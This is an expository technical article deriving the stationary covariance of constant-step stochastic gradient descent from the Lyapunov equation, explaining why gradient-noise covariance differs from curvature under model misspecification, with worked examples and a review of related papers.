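# The stationary covariance of SGD: the Lyapunov equation, and why curvature alone does not determine it

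## Curvature, gradient noise and misspecified models

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to fit large models to data. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts each example, and SGD lowers the average loss in many small steps, each based on a handful of examples rather than the whole dataset. The idea dates to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. If the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate, SGD settles at a minimum of the loss. With a constant step size, it usually approaches a minimum faster but then keeps wandering around it.

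The stationary covariance Σ, which describes this wandering, is the covariance matrix of the SGD iterates (the successive parameter values) once their distribution has stopped changing. Near a minimum, Σ approximately solves the Lyapunov equation HΣ + ΣH = (η/b)G, where η is the step size and b is the number of examples per step. H is the curvature of the loss, which pulls the iterates back toward the minimum. G measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another, and this variation pushes the iterates around.

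The curvature matrix H and the noise matrix G are equal when the loss comes from a correct statistical model. If the model is wrong, they generally differ, and a calculation from curvature alone gives the wrong stationary covariance. Analyses of SGD often treat the two as interchangeable. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, write that people often mistake the noise matrix for a curvature matrix, so it is worth defining both carefully.

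### Why SGD keeps moving

Write ℓ(θ; z) for the loss of the parameter vector θ on one example z. The examples come from a distribution with unknown density q, and the expected loss is L(θ) = E_q[ℓ(θ; Z)], where E_q averages over q. SGD repeats the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ,

in which gₜ is the average of the gradients ∇ℓ(θₜ; z) over a mini-batch of b examples.

At a minimum θ⋆ the gradient of L is zero, so the gradients of the individual examples average to zero, but each one need not be zero. For example, suppose we estimate a mean with the squared loss ½(z − θ)². The gradient for one example is θ − z, and the minimum is the mean of the distribution. Even at the minimum, a step on a single example moves θ towards that example. The mean of a batch of ten examples almost never equals the distribution's mean exactly, so the next step moves θ away from the minimum. Because η is fixed, these steps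 don't shrink to zero as training continues.

Convergence theory has a blunt version of this. Thomas and colleagues quote a bound due to Schmidt, for losses whose curvature stays between two positive limits, in which the expected excess loss has two parts. One part decays geometrically. The other is a constant floor: a quarter of the step size, times a bound on the mean squared gradient, times the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Their objection is that single constants for curvature and noise hide how the two relate direction by direction, and for that one needs matrices:

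H = ∇²L(θ⋆) = E_q[∇²ℓ(θ⋆; Z)]

G = Cov_q(∇ℓ(θ⋆; Z)) = E_q[∇ℓ(θ⋆; Z) ∇ℓ(θ⋆; Z)ᵀ]

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. At a small displacement δ from the minimum, the average gradient is roughly Hδ, so H determines how strong the restoring force is in each direction. G is the covariance of the gradient across examples. The second expression for G is valid only where the mean gradient is zero. Elsewhere the two expressions differ by ∇L∇Lᵀ, and Thomas and colleagues criticize much of the literature on continuous-time models of SGD for confusing them.

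These definitions do not by themselves imply any relationship between G and H. If we add a random linear term aᵀθ to each example's loss, where a has mean zero and is independent of everything else, the expected loss does not change, so neither does H, but G increases by the covariance of a.

### The noise in a mini-batch

Suppose first that every step uses fresh examples, independent draws from q. The covariance of an average of b independent terms is the covariance of one term divided by b, so at the minimum

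Cov(g) = G/b.

This does not require the noise to be Gaussian. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a version for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. They conclude that the batch size b changes the scale of the noise but not its shape, so doubling b halves the noise variance in every direction. The ratio η/b, which they call the effective temperature, then sets the overall size of the fluctuations.

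Most real training reuses a fixed dataset of n examples. If each batch consists of b different examples picked at random from the n, the covariance for that dataset is exactly

Cov(g | data) = (1/b)(1 − b/n) Sₙ,

where Sₙ is the sample covariance of the n per-example gradients, with the usual divisor n − 1. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman get this from indicator variables. Let Iᵢ be 1 if example i is in the batch and 0 if not. Each indicator has variance (b/n)(1 − b/n). Any two have the slightly negative covariance −b(n − b)/(n²(n − 1)), because a place in the batch that goes to one example is lost to the others. Now subtract the mean gradient from all n gradients, which does not affect the covariance. The centred gradients sum to zero, so the products of different gradients add up to minus the products of each gradient with itself, and collecting terms gives the formula.

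When b = n, the noise vanishes because every step uses all the data. For a batch of 64 from 50,000 examples, the correction reduces the noise covariance by about 0.13%, which is negligible. For a batch of 500 from 5,000, it reduces it by 10%.

The correction is consistent with G/b if the dataset is also treated as random. Averaged over possible datasets, the noise within a dataset has covariance (1/b − 1/n)G. The dataset's mean gradient also varies between datasets, with covariance G/n, and the two covariances add up to G/b. In a run on one fixed dataset, the G/n part shifts the minimum from θ⋆ to θ̂, the point that minimises the training loss, but does not add to the iterates' fluctuations around θ̂.

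### The information equality

Everything so far holds for any smooth loss. Now suppose the loss is a negative log-likelihood, ℓ(θ; z) = −log p(z; θ), where p(z; θ) is the density a statistical model gives to example z. We can then define a third matrix, the Fisher information F(θ), which is the covariance of ∇log p(Z; θ) when Z is drawn from the model at the same θ.

F has a second expression as an average curvature. The proof starts from the fact that a density integrates to one:

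∫ p(z; θ) dz = 1 for every θ.

Differentiate with respect to θ under the integral sign, using ∇p = p ∇log p:

∫ p(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ) dz = 0.

So the gradient of the log-likelihood has mean zero under the model. Differentiate once more. The product rule gives one term from the log-gradient and one from the density in front of it:

∫ p(z; θ) [∇²log p(z; θ) + ∇log p(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)ᵀ] dz = 0.

The product of gradients integrates to F(θ). Moving the other term across, and writing E_θ for an average over data from the model at θ,

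F(θ) = E_θ[−∇²log p(Z; θ)] = E_θ[∇²ℓ(θ; Z)].

The identity depends only on the family of densities, so it holds at every θ even when the model is wrong, provided the model is smooth enough to differentiate under the integral. H and G, however, are averages over the data distribution q. If q = p(·; θ⋆), then E_q and E_θ are the same average at θ⋆, so H = G = F. This is the information equality, and replacing E_θ with E_q is the step that requires the data to come from the model.

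Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, makes the same point by noting that the differentiation works only if the same θ appears in the density that weights the average and inside the logarithm. If the true density lies outside the family, no value of θ gives the weighting density.

In supervised learning, each example consists of an input x and a label y, and the model usually describes only y given x. All three matrices use inputs from the data, so correct specification constrains only p(y | x; θ).

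### What a wrong model converges to

A misspecified model is a family of densities that does not contain q. It has no true parameter, yet maximum likelihood still converges to something definite. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(Z) − log p(Z; θ)], is a measure of how far p is from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the densities agree. Rearranging,

L(θ) = KL(q ‖ p(·; θ)) − E_q[log q(Z)].

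The last term does not involve θ, so minimising the expected loss is the same as minimising the divergence. Stanford's *Lecture 16 — MLE under model misspecification* (2016) concludes that the fitted parameter converges to that of the family member closest to the truth, as measured by this divergence. That parameter is θ⋆.

The first identity still holds at θ⋆, because the mean gradient under q is zero at a minimum. The second need not hold, because being at a minimum does not force the covariance of the gradients to match the average curvature.

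For example, the exponential model, which Stanford also uses, gives the gaps z between buses the density λe^(−λz). The loss is λz − log λ, with first derivative z − 1/λ and second derivative 1/λ². The minimum is at λ⋆ = 1/E[Z], so H = F = E[Z]² and G = Var(Z). If the data are exponential, the variance equals the squared mean and all three are equal. If the buses run close to timetable, the variance is far below the squared mean, so G is far below H. The curvature depends only on the average gap, so it is the same for punctual and erratic buses with the same average gap.

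In this example H and F stay equal even though the model is wrong. The same happens whenever the second derivative of the loss does not depend on the label, as in linear and logistic regression. Thomas and colleagues credit this point to James Martens. In these cases only G differs from the other two matrices, so checking that the Hessian agrees with the Fisher information does not test whether the gradient noise matches them.

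Thomas and colleagues also show that the squared distance between G and H is at most a constant times the χ² divergence between data and model, ∫ (q − p)²/p, which is zero for a correct model. They warn against assuming that training closes this gap as it improves the fit. The χ² divergence correlates poorly with the loss, because a single outcome to which the model gives far too little probability can make the divergence enormous. Since the bound is only an upper bound, the gap can also be small when the divergence is large.

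The misleading name "empirical Fisher" has made the confusion worse. In machine learning, it refers to the sum of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over the training set, which at the minimum is G apart from the factor n. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that this sum is not a sample estimate of F, because its labels come from the data, while F requires labels from the model's own predictions. (Sampling one label per input from the model would give an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation.) They find that the empirical Fisher and F approach each other at a minimum only if the model is correct and there is enough data for its capacity.

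Both conditions are hard to meet. A model can predict well and still be misspecified, and the misspecified logistic regressions in Kunstner and colleagues' examples were the more accurate classifiers. Very large networks tend not to meet the condition on the amount of data. They fit almost every training example, so the individual training gradients, and therefore G, become nearly zero, while H generally does not. SGD can then almost stop moving even with a constant step size.

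### Mismatch of scale and mismatch of shape

The mildest mismatch between the matrices is one of scale, where G = cH for some number c. The noise then differs from the curvature by the same factor in every direction, and a change of step size or batch size can compensate for it.

Any other mismatch between G and H is one of shape. They may have the same eigenvectors but eigenvalues in different proportions, or their eigenvectors may differ too. Changing η or b cannot correct a mismatch of shape, because each rescales the noise equally in all directions. When the mean of a vector is estimated with a squared loss, H is the identity matrix and G is the covariance of the data, so the mismatch is one of scale if the components are uncorrelated with equal variances, and one of shape otherwise. In regression, noise that varies with the input can also cause a mismatch of shape, as a later numerical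 example shows.

Thomas and colleagues trained five kinds of small neural network model, from logistic regression to convolutional networks, on three image datasets. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels so that they could compute all three matrices exactly. They compared the matrices' scale by the ratio of traces and their shape by the cosine of the angle between them. H starts out unaligned with the others but quickly aligns, and the cosines between all three matrices become very high. F and H are about the same size, and G is larger, so the mismatch appears to be one of scale. *Flatness After All?* (2025) builds on this by treating G as roughly proportional to F, with a factor that changes during training, although it acknowledges that no general equality holds.

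The largest eigenvalues dominate the cosine, however, so a few shared directions can bring it close to 1 even if the remaining directions differ. More recent papers compare the directions separately. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) finds near-perfect overlap between the nine leading directions of H and G in ten-class classifiers, which fits the earlier result. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) also examines lower-ranked eigenvectors, in the attention layers of a small Transformer trained on sentiment classification. The spaces spanned by the top five eigenvectors overlap by 0.75 to 0.90, but the overlap is only about 0.1 for the eigenvectors ranked 180 to 200.

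Those Transformer figures come from steps 100 and 1,000 of training, which may be far from a minimum, so they are not quite measurements of G and H as defined above. They still give good reason not to read "aligned" as "proportional". The evidence for alignment is weakest in directions of low curvature, which matter for Σ because little pulls the iterates back along them.

### The covariance of a fitted parameter

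H and G also govern a different kind of spread. Fit the model exactly, with no SGD noise, to n independent examples, and call the result θ̂. A new dataset would give a slightly different θ̂. To find its covariance, let Lₙ be the average loss on the n examples. Its gradient is zero at θ̂, and a first-order Taylor expansion around θ⋆ gives

0 = ∇Lₙ(θ̂) ≈ ∇Lₙ(θ⋆) + ∇²Lₙ(θ⋆)(θ̂ − θ⋆).

For large n the law of large numbers lets H stand in for ∇²Lₙ(θ⋆), so

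θ̂ − θ⋆ ≈ −H⁻¹ ∇Lₙ(θ⋆).

The gradient on the right is an average of n independent terms with mean zero and covariance G, so its covariance is G/n, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal. Multiplying a random vector by a matrix A turns its covariance M into AMAᵀ. Hence

Cov(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n.

The matrix H⁻¹GH⁻¹ is the sandwich covariance. In Geyer's explanation of the name, G is the ham and the two copies of H⁻¹ are the bread. The derivation doesn't use the information equality or the fact that the loss is a log-likelihood.

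This theory comes mainly from Peter Huber and White. In 1967, Huber gave very general conditions for maximum likelihood to converge under a wrong model. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, set out a unified framework, showed that the standard significance tests are invalid under misspecification, and used the information matrix to build tests for misspecification.

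If the model is correct, G cancels one of the two inverses and the covariance is H⁻¹/n, the textbook result. Wang, Ding and Huggins (2026), in *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, note that H⁻¹/n is also the large-sample covariance of the Bayesian posterior, even when the model is wrong. A posterior from a wrong model can therefore be narrower or wider than the sampling distribution of θ̂. Correct specification has no meaning for a loss that does not come from a likelihood, and they argue that H⁻¹ is then not a coherent target.

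The inverse of the sandwich, HG⁻¹H, is called the Godambe information, after the statistician V. P. Godambe. It is the information in one example, and multiplying it by n gives the inverse of the covariance of θ̂. When the model is correct, it equals F.

G alone is generally neither the sandwich nor the Godambe information, as Zantedeschi and Muthuraman explicitly warn. The mistake is easy to make because G does equal the Godambe information when the model is correct. In the bus example, the units show that G cannot be the variance of the estimate of λ. With gaps in minutes, G = Var(Z) is in minutes squared. But λ is a rate per minute, so the variance of its estimate must be in units of one over minutes squared, as the sandwich, Var(Z)/E[Z]⁴, is.

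The sandwich covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n also differs from the stationary covariance Σ of SGD. The sandwich describes how the minimum θ̂ varies between datasets, and it shrinks as n grows. Σ describes how the iterates vary within a single run, and if every step uses fresh examples, it depends on η and b but not on n. The Lyapunov equation for Σ combines H and G in a different way. In SGD, the full sandwich appears only in the covariance of the average of many iterates.

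## A quadratic loss with constant noise: deriving the Lyapunov equation

The stationary covariance is easiest to find when the loss is exactly quadratic and the gradient noise has the same covariance everywhere. The earlier example of estimating a mean with a squared loss meets both conditions. If z̄ₜ is the mean of the batch at step t, the SGD update is

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + η z̄ₜ.

After many steps, θ is a weighted average of past batch means, and the weights η, η(1 − η), η(1 − η)² and so on shrink with age. Each batch mean has variance v/b, where v is the variance of the data. The batches are independent, so adding up the squared weights gives the variance of θ:

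Σ = (η/b) · v/(2 − η).

In this problem H = 1 and G = v, so the Lyapunov equation gives Σ = (η/b) · v/2. This agrees with the exact variance when η is small. At η = 1, each step replaces θ with the latest batch mean, whose variance is v/b, twice what the Lyapunov equation gives. With many parameters, there is again an exact answer and an approximation for small steps.

### The exact recursion

Write δₜ = θₜ − θ⋆ for the displacement from the minimum. For a quadratic loss the average gradient is exactly Hδₜ. The mini-batch gradient adds noise ξₜ with mean zero and covariance G/b, so

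δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)δₜ − ηξₜ.

If every step uses fresh examples, the new noise is uncorrelated with δₜ and the covariances of the two terms add:

Σₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)Σₜ(I − ηH) + (η²/b)G.

At stationarity Σₜ₊₁ and Σₜ are the same matrix, so

Σ = (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + (η²/b)G.

Multiply out the product, cancel Σ from both sides and divide by η:

HΣ + ΣH − ηHΣH = (η/b)G.

This equation holds at any step size for which SGD is stable, and Zantedeschi and Muthuraman use it as their benchmark for SGD near a minimum. The term ηHΣH is smaller than the other terms on the left by a factor of about the step size times the curvature. Dropping it leaves the Lyapunov equation HΣ + ΣH = (η/b)G.

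Each step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector of H by 1 − ηh, where h is the corresponding eigenvalue. This shrinks the displacement only if ηh lies between 0 and 2, so SGD is stable when η < 2/h_max, where h_max is the largest eigenvalue. Σₜ then converges to the same Σ from any starting point. Above that limit, gradient descent diverges even without noise.

### The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck approximation

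Most papers on the subject reach the Lyapunov equation by a different route, in which a continuous-time process stands in for SGD. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, base it on four assumptions:

1. The mini-batch noise is Gaussian. The central limit theorem supports this, because the gradient is an average of b independent terms.
2. The noise covariance does not change with θ. This is reasonable if the iterates stay in a small region around the minimum.
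3. A continuous-time equation can replace the discrete steps. For this the gradients or the step size must be small.
4. The loss is quadratic, with positive definite H, wherever the iterates go. This suits a smooth loss with a deep minimum, since the time SGD needs to escape from a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier.

Together these give the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process

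dδ = −ηHδ dt + (η/√b) B dW,

where t counts steps, B is any matrix with BBᵀ = G, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, an earlier conference version, measure time as s = ηt instead and write

dδ = −Hδ ds + √(η/b) B dW.

The two equations describe the same process on different time scales. The variance of Brownian motion grows in proportion to time, so rescaling time by a factor of η multiplies the noise coefficient by √η and the drift toward the minimum by η.

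To find the covariance, consider the noise that entered u units of time ago (on the slower clock). The pull of the curvature has since multiplied it by the matrix e^(−Hu). Adding up the contributions of all past noise gives

Σ = (η/b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−Hu) G e^(−Hu) du.

We now compute HΣ + ΣH. The integrand becomes minus the derivative of e^(−Hu) G e^(−Hu) with respect to u. The integral is therefore the value of that expression at u = 0, which is G, minus its limit at infinity, which is zero. Hence HΣ + ΣH = (η/b)G. Mandt and colleagues give essentially this proof in their appendix.

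The exact recursion needs fewer assumptions than this. It requires a quadratic loss, a constant noise covariance and independent successive batches, but the noise can have any distribution with finite variance. Heavy-tailed gradient noise gives the same Σ as Gaussian noise with the same G. The Gaussian assumption affects only the form of the stationary distribution, and replacing discrete steps with continuous time removes the ηHΣH term.

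The continuous-time derivation extends easily to other algorithms. For SGD with momentum, where each step keeps a fraction 1 − μ of the previous one, Mandt and colleagues find the same equation with η/(μb) in place of η/b. In this approximation, momentum changes the size of the stationary covariance but not its shape.

### Why the diffusion appears only after rescaling

As the step size η goes to zero at a fixed batch size, the path of the SGD iterates converges to gradient flow, the deterministic solution of dθ/ds = −∇L(θ), rather than to a diffusion. Reaching a fixed time T on the slower clock takes T/η steps. Each step adds noise with covariance (η²/b)G, so together they add about (ηT/b)G, which vanishes as η goes to zero. The gradient steps are each proportional to η in size, so their combined effect over T/η steps does not vanish.

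Zantedeschi and Muthuraman prove this and then magnify what is left. They subtract the gradient-flow path from the SGD path and multiply the difference by √(b/η). As η shrinks, this magnified difference converges to a linear diffusion, and the covariance of its noise is G. If SGD starts at the minimum, gradient flow stays there, and the limit is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process whose covariance Σ_U solves

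HΣ_U + Σ_U H = G.

Undoing the magnification gives Σ ≈ (η/b)Σ_U. Dividing the step size by 100 therefore divides the standard deviation of the iterates by 10. The magnification grows by the same factor, so the two changes cancel, which is why a limit exists.

Their theorem covers a fixed stretch of time, whereas a stationary covariance describes SGD after it has run indefinitely. They avoid claiming that SGD on a general loss has a stationary distribution. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, the exact recursion determines the covariance, but other losses need a separate argument.

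The rescaling idea is much older than its use in machine learning. In *Asymptotic Properties of Stochastic Approximations with Constant Coefficients*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1981, Kushner and Huang (1979) divided the displacement by the square root of the step size and showed that the result converges to a linear Gaussian diffusion. If the algorithm runs long enough before observation starts, the limit is the stationary version of that diffusion. They believed these were the first such results for constant step sizes. Almost all the theory at the time assumed shrinking steps, although engineers usually kept the step size constant so that the algorithm could track drifting parameters. Pflug's *Stochastic Minimization with Constant Step-Size* (1986) studied the corresponding limit laws for minimisation, and recent papers cite it as a source of the covariance equation.

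### Solving for Σ in the eigenbasis of H

The Lyapunov equation looks like a coupled system, but it separates in coordinates along the eigenvectors of H. If h₁, h₂, … are the eigenvalues, the entry of HΣ + ΣH in row i and column j is (hᵢ + hⱼ)Σᵢⱼ. Hence

Σᵢⱼ = (η/b) Gᵢⱼ / (hᵢ + hⱼ).

The exact equation separates too, with a slightly smaller denominator:

Σᵢⱼ = (η/b) Gᵢⱼ / (hᵢ + hⱼ − ηhᵢhⱼ).

For the diagonal entries, the small-step formula reduces to (η/2b)Gᵢᵢ/hᵢ, so the variance of the iterates in each direction depends on the ratio of noise to curvature there. The exact variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηhᵢ/2), which matters mainly in the steepest directions. This factor is about 1.05 when ηhᵢ = 0.1, 1.33 at 0.5 and 2 at 1, and it grows without limit as ηhᵢ approaches 2.

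The problem in the flattest directions is instead slow convergence. A displacement along eigenvector i decays over roughly 1/(ηhᵢ) steps. If the curvatures differ by a factor of 100, the spread in the flattest direction takes about 100 times as long to settle as the spread in the steepest, so a short run will usually give a poor estimate of it.

Off the diagonal, curvature weakens correlations. Suppose the noise in directions i and j has correlation ρ. Dividing Σᵢⱼ by the two standard deviations shows that the iterates have correlation

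ρ · 2√(hᵢhⱼ)/(hᵢ + hⱼ).

The factor after ρ is the geometric mean of the two curvatures divided by their arithmetic mean, so it is at most 1 and equals 1 only when the curvatures are equal. A noisy batch may push the iterate along both directions at once, but the steep coordinate returns toward the minimum faster than the flat one, which weakens the correlation between them.

Because of the same effect, Σ can have full rank even when G does not, contrary to a remark by Mandt and colleagues. Take H = diag(1, 0.1) and let every entry of G be 1, so that the noise acts only along the line where the two coordinates are equal. With η/b = 0.01, the variances are 0.005 and 0.05 and the covariance is 0.0091. The determinant is positive, so Σ has full rank. Each noise displacement starts along the line but decays faster in the direction of higher curvature, so it turns away from the line and the iterates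 spread over the plane. Σ loses rank only if some eigenvector of H receives no noise. This could matter for large models, where G often has low rank.

### Spread and excess loss

When G = H, as the information equality gives for a correct model, the solution is

Σ = (η/2b) I.

The iterates spread equally in every direction because steeper directions pull them back harder but also receive proportionally more noise, and the two effects cancel. Conversely, putting Σ = cI into the Lyapunov equation gives G = (2cb/η)H, so an even spread requires noise proportional to curvature. The exact variance is (η/b)/(2 − ηhᵢ), so at larger steps the spread is slightly greater in steep directions.

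The spread also has a cost. For a quadratic loss, the average excess loss over the minimum is the mean of ½δᵀHδ, which is ½tr(HΣ). (The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) Taking the trace of both sides of the Lyapunov equation gives 2tr(HΣ) = (η/b)tr(G), and so

½tr(HΣ) = (η/4b) tr(G).

To leading order, the excess loss depends on the total noise, but not on the curvature or on how the noise is distributed over directions. If we keep G fixed and make a direction steeper, a given displacement along it raises the loss more, but the displacements shrink enough to compensate. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the shape of G by measuring the loss of a long SGD run. The exact excess loss is (η/2b) times the sum of Gᵢᵢ/(2 − ηhᵢ), which depends on the curvature through the finite-step term ηhᵢ.

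Distance from the minimum behaves differently. Multiply the Lyapunov equation on the left by H⁻¹ to get Σ + H⁻¹ΣH = (η/b)H⁻¹G. Both terms on the left have the same trace, so

tr(Σ) = (η/2b) tr(H⁻¹G).

This total does depend on how the noise is distributed across directions of different curvature. A unit of noise in a direction with h = 0.1 contributes ten times as much as the same noise in a direction with h = 1. The identity holds whether or not H and G share eigenvectors, and Zantedeschi and Muthuraman also derive it.

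### An example with two parameters

Take H = diag(1, 0.1), so the first direction is ten times as steep as the second, and let η/b = 0.01. The small-step solution for three noise matrices is:

| G | Variance, steep direction | Variance, flat direction | Covariance | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.00275 |
| I | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.005 |
| [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.005 |

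All three cases have the same curvature, so assuming G = H would give the first row every time. For G = I, that would understate the variance in the flat direction by a factor of ten. The last two rows have different covariances but the same excess loss, because both noise matrices have trace 2.

The off-diagonal entry in the last row is a useful check on a common temptation. With one parameter, Σ = (η/2b)G/H. A natural guess for matrices is to replace the division by H⁻¹ and average the two possible orders of multiplication:

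(η/4b)(H⁻¹G + GH⁻¹).

This shortcut gets the diagonal entries right in the eigenbasis of H, and therefore the total spread. But it gives an off-diagonal entry of 0.0138, about three times the correct value of 0.0045. In general, it overstates off-diagonal entries by a factor of (hᵢ + hⱼ)²/(4hᵢhⱼ). The noise here has correlation 0.5 and the iterates have correlation 0.29, but the shortcut gives 0.87. If the noise correlation were above about 0.58, the shortcut would give a correlation greater than 1, which is impossible. The shortcut is exact only when H and G have the same eigenvectors, since Σ is then (η/2b)H⁻¹G.

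The temperature η/b also doesn't quite determine the stationary covariance matrix. For the third noise matrix, η = 0.1 with b = 10 gives exact variances of 0.0053 and 0.0503, close to those in the table. With η = 1 and b = 100 the temperature is the same, but the variance in the steep direction is about twice as large, at 0.01, and the covariance between the two directions rises to 0.005. As the step size and batch size grow together, the small-step formula should fail first in the steepest directions.

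### Does the noise concentrate in flat directions?

If the model is correct, G equals the Fisher information, so gradient noise is small in directions where the data carry little information about the parameters. With G = H = diag(1, 0.1), the noise variance in the flat direction is a tenth of that in the steep one. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman suggest the opposite, that gradient noise concentrates along these "statistically flat directions", and that this is partly why small batches work well.

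The claim that small batches explore flat directions may mean that the iterates spread out more along those directions. This is true when G = I, where the variance is proportional to 1/hᵢ, but only because the gradient pulls the iterates back weakly along flat directions. When G = H, the spread is the same in every direction. In general, the iterates spread more along the flatter of two directions if Gᵢᵢ/hᵢ is larger there. A misspecified model can raise or lower this ratio, so mini-batch sampling does not guarantee that the iterates spread more along flat directions.

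### Tests in simulations and on real data

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman's simplest simulation has two parameters and the same curvature matrix, diag(1, 0.1). They simulate an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process rather than SGD itself, scaled so that HΣ + ΣH = (2/b)G. When they increase the batch size b, the variances fall as 1/b. They then give G the eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 and rotate its eigenvectors relative to those of H. When the stronger noise lies along the steep direction, the equation gives a variance of 1.5/b in that direction and 5/b in the flat direction. After a rotation of 90 degrees, these become 0.5/b and 15/b, so the variance in the flat direction triples although the total noise is unchanged. At angles in between, the two coordinates are correlated. The simulated variances follow the predicted curves closely.

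They also repeat the rotation with isotropic noise (equally strong in all directions) that has the same trace as G. The covariance between the coordinates then stays at zero at every angle, so no single temperature can reproduce the tilt caused by the rotated noise.

The more demanding simulations run the SGD recursion with ten parameters. The curvatures are evenly spaced on a log scale from 1 to 100, and G is a random matrix with eigenvalues between 0.5 and 5. One experiment uses η = 0.005 and b = 64 and measures tr(HΣ), which is twice the excess loss, over 2,000 runs. The exact equation predicts 8.63 × 10⁻⁴. The values measured between steps 300 and 10,000 lie between 8.55 and 8.72 × 10⁻⁴, within about 1% of the prediction. Isotropic noise with the same trace gives nearly the same plateau, as the trace identity implies, and the values measured with it are within 1.3% of the prediction for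 that noise.

This is precise enough to distinguish the two equations. The small-step formula gives about 7.98 × 10⁻⁴ for this setting, and the measurements are clearly higher. With ηh = 0.5 in the steepest direction, the finite-step correction raises the plateau by about 8%.

Since the loss cannot distinguish the two kinds of noise, another experiment measures the variance of the iterates along each of the three leading eigenvectors of G and divides it by the variance under trace-matched isotropic noise. The ratios are 1.76, 1.33 and 1.35, against predictions of 1.77, 1.40 and 1.33. The second ratio is 5% below its prediction, a gap that chance could produce in 800 runs. This test is less direct, though, because the step size decays as 1.2/(t + 50). The covariance then solves a shifted version of the Lyapunov equation, while the predictions come from the constant-step version. The result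 is still good evidence that anisotropic noise changes the variance along individual directions in a way that the total size of the noise cannot explain.

In the last of these experiments, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman test the role of η/b. They run eight combinations of step sizes from 0.001 to 0.005 and batch sizes from 32 to 128, and divide tr(HΣ) by η/b. If the temperature alone sets the scale, all eight curves should level off at the same value, and they settle near the predicted 10.22. These settings span a factor of 20 in η/b, not the two orders of magnitude the paper reports. The agreement also cannot be exact. Dividing the earlier plateau of 8.63 × 10⁻⁴ by its η/b gives 11.05, so the runs with the largest step size should level off about 8% above the predicted value, and those with the smallest about 1% above it.

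These simulations confirm the algebra, but they assume a quadratic loss and constant noise, so they can't show that those assumptions suit a real model. Mandt and colleagues test the equation on real data by running constant-step SGD for linear regression on 4,898 wines and 45,730 protein structures, and for logistic regression on 245,057 examples from a skin-segmentation dataset. They compare the covariance of the iterates with the solution of the Lyapunov equation, in two-dimensional projections and, for the wine data, across all 11 parameters. In the plots, the two agree very well. The wine data, with the fewest examples, needed a larger step size, and there they saw some effect of the discrete steps.

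The noise in regression varies with θ, so this agreement is more informative than agreement in a simulation with a fixed G. However, the evidence covers only small models with well-behaved losses and a single minimum.

### How close the stationary distribution is to a Gaussian

A covariance matrix does not determine a distribution. In the mean-estimation example with η = 1 and b = 1, each iterate is the latest data point, so the iterates are as skewed or heavy-tailed as the data. With a small step size, θ averages over roughly 1/η batches and is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Several papers from 2026 quantify how close to Gaussian it is.

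In *Steady-State Behavior of Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study smooth losses whose curvature is bounded away from zero, with independent noise that has a finite third moment. They divide the displacement by √η and show that its stationary distribution is within a constant times √η log(1/η) of the Gaussian whose covariance solves the Lyapunov equation. They measure this gap by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their results cover losses that are not quadratic and establish that the stationary distribution exists, which the fixed-time theorem leaves open.

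We would expect the rate √η from the averaging picture, because the error in the central limit theorem for n terms is typically of order 1/√n, and here n is about 1/η. Wang and colleagues attribute the logarithm to their method of proof and remove it for one parameter. *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (Seo, 2026) removes it in any fixed number of dimensions, for bounded noise. Without the magnification, the error is at most of order η and the fluctuations are of order √η, so the relative error is at most of order √η. If the bound is tight, halving the relative error requires a step size four times smaller.

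Seo also allows the noise to be correlated over time, as it may be when the data come from a time series. The matrix on the right of the Lyapunov equation must then be the long-run covariance, which is the covariance of a single noise term plus its covariances with all earlier and later terms. These extra terms are zero for fresh independent batches. In one small example, the noise at each step depends on the current and previous flips of a coin, in a way that makes successive noise terms uncorrelated but not independent. The limiting covariance is the same as for independent noise, but the dependence makes the stationary distribution lopsided. Its distance from the Gaussian is at least a constant times √η, so the √η rate cannot be improved in general.

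SGD also takes time to reach the stationary regime. Haque, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Accurately Can a Gaussian Approximate Stochastic Approximation Iterates?*, bound the distance to a Gaussian after a finite number of steps. One part of their bound decays exponentially with the number of steps, and another, of order √η up to logarithmic factors, remains however long the run is.

These bounds are less informative about rare, large deviations. For the probability that the magnified displacement in a given direction exceeds a, Wang and colleagues get an error of at most a constant times η^(1/4) √log(1/η)/a. A Gaussian tail shrinks far faster than 1/a, so for large enough a, the permitted error is much larger than the probability being approximated. Wang and colleagues recommend the bound for studying large deviations because it shrinks as a grows, but estimating how often SGD strays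 far from the minimum requires a different tool.

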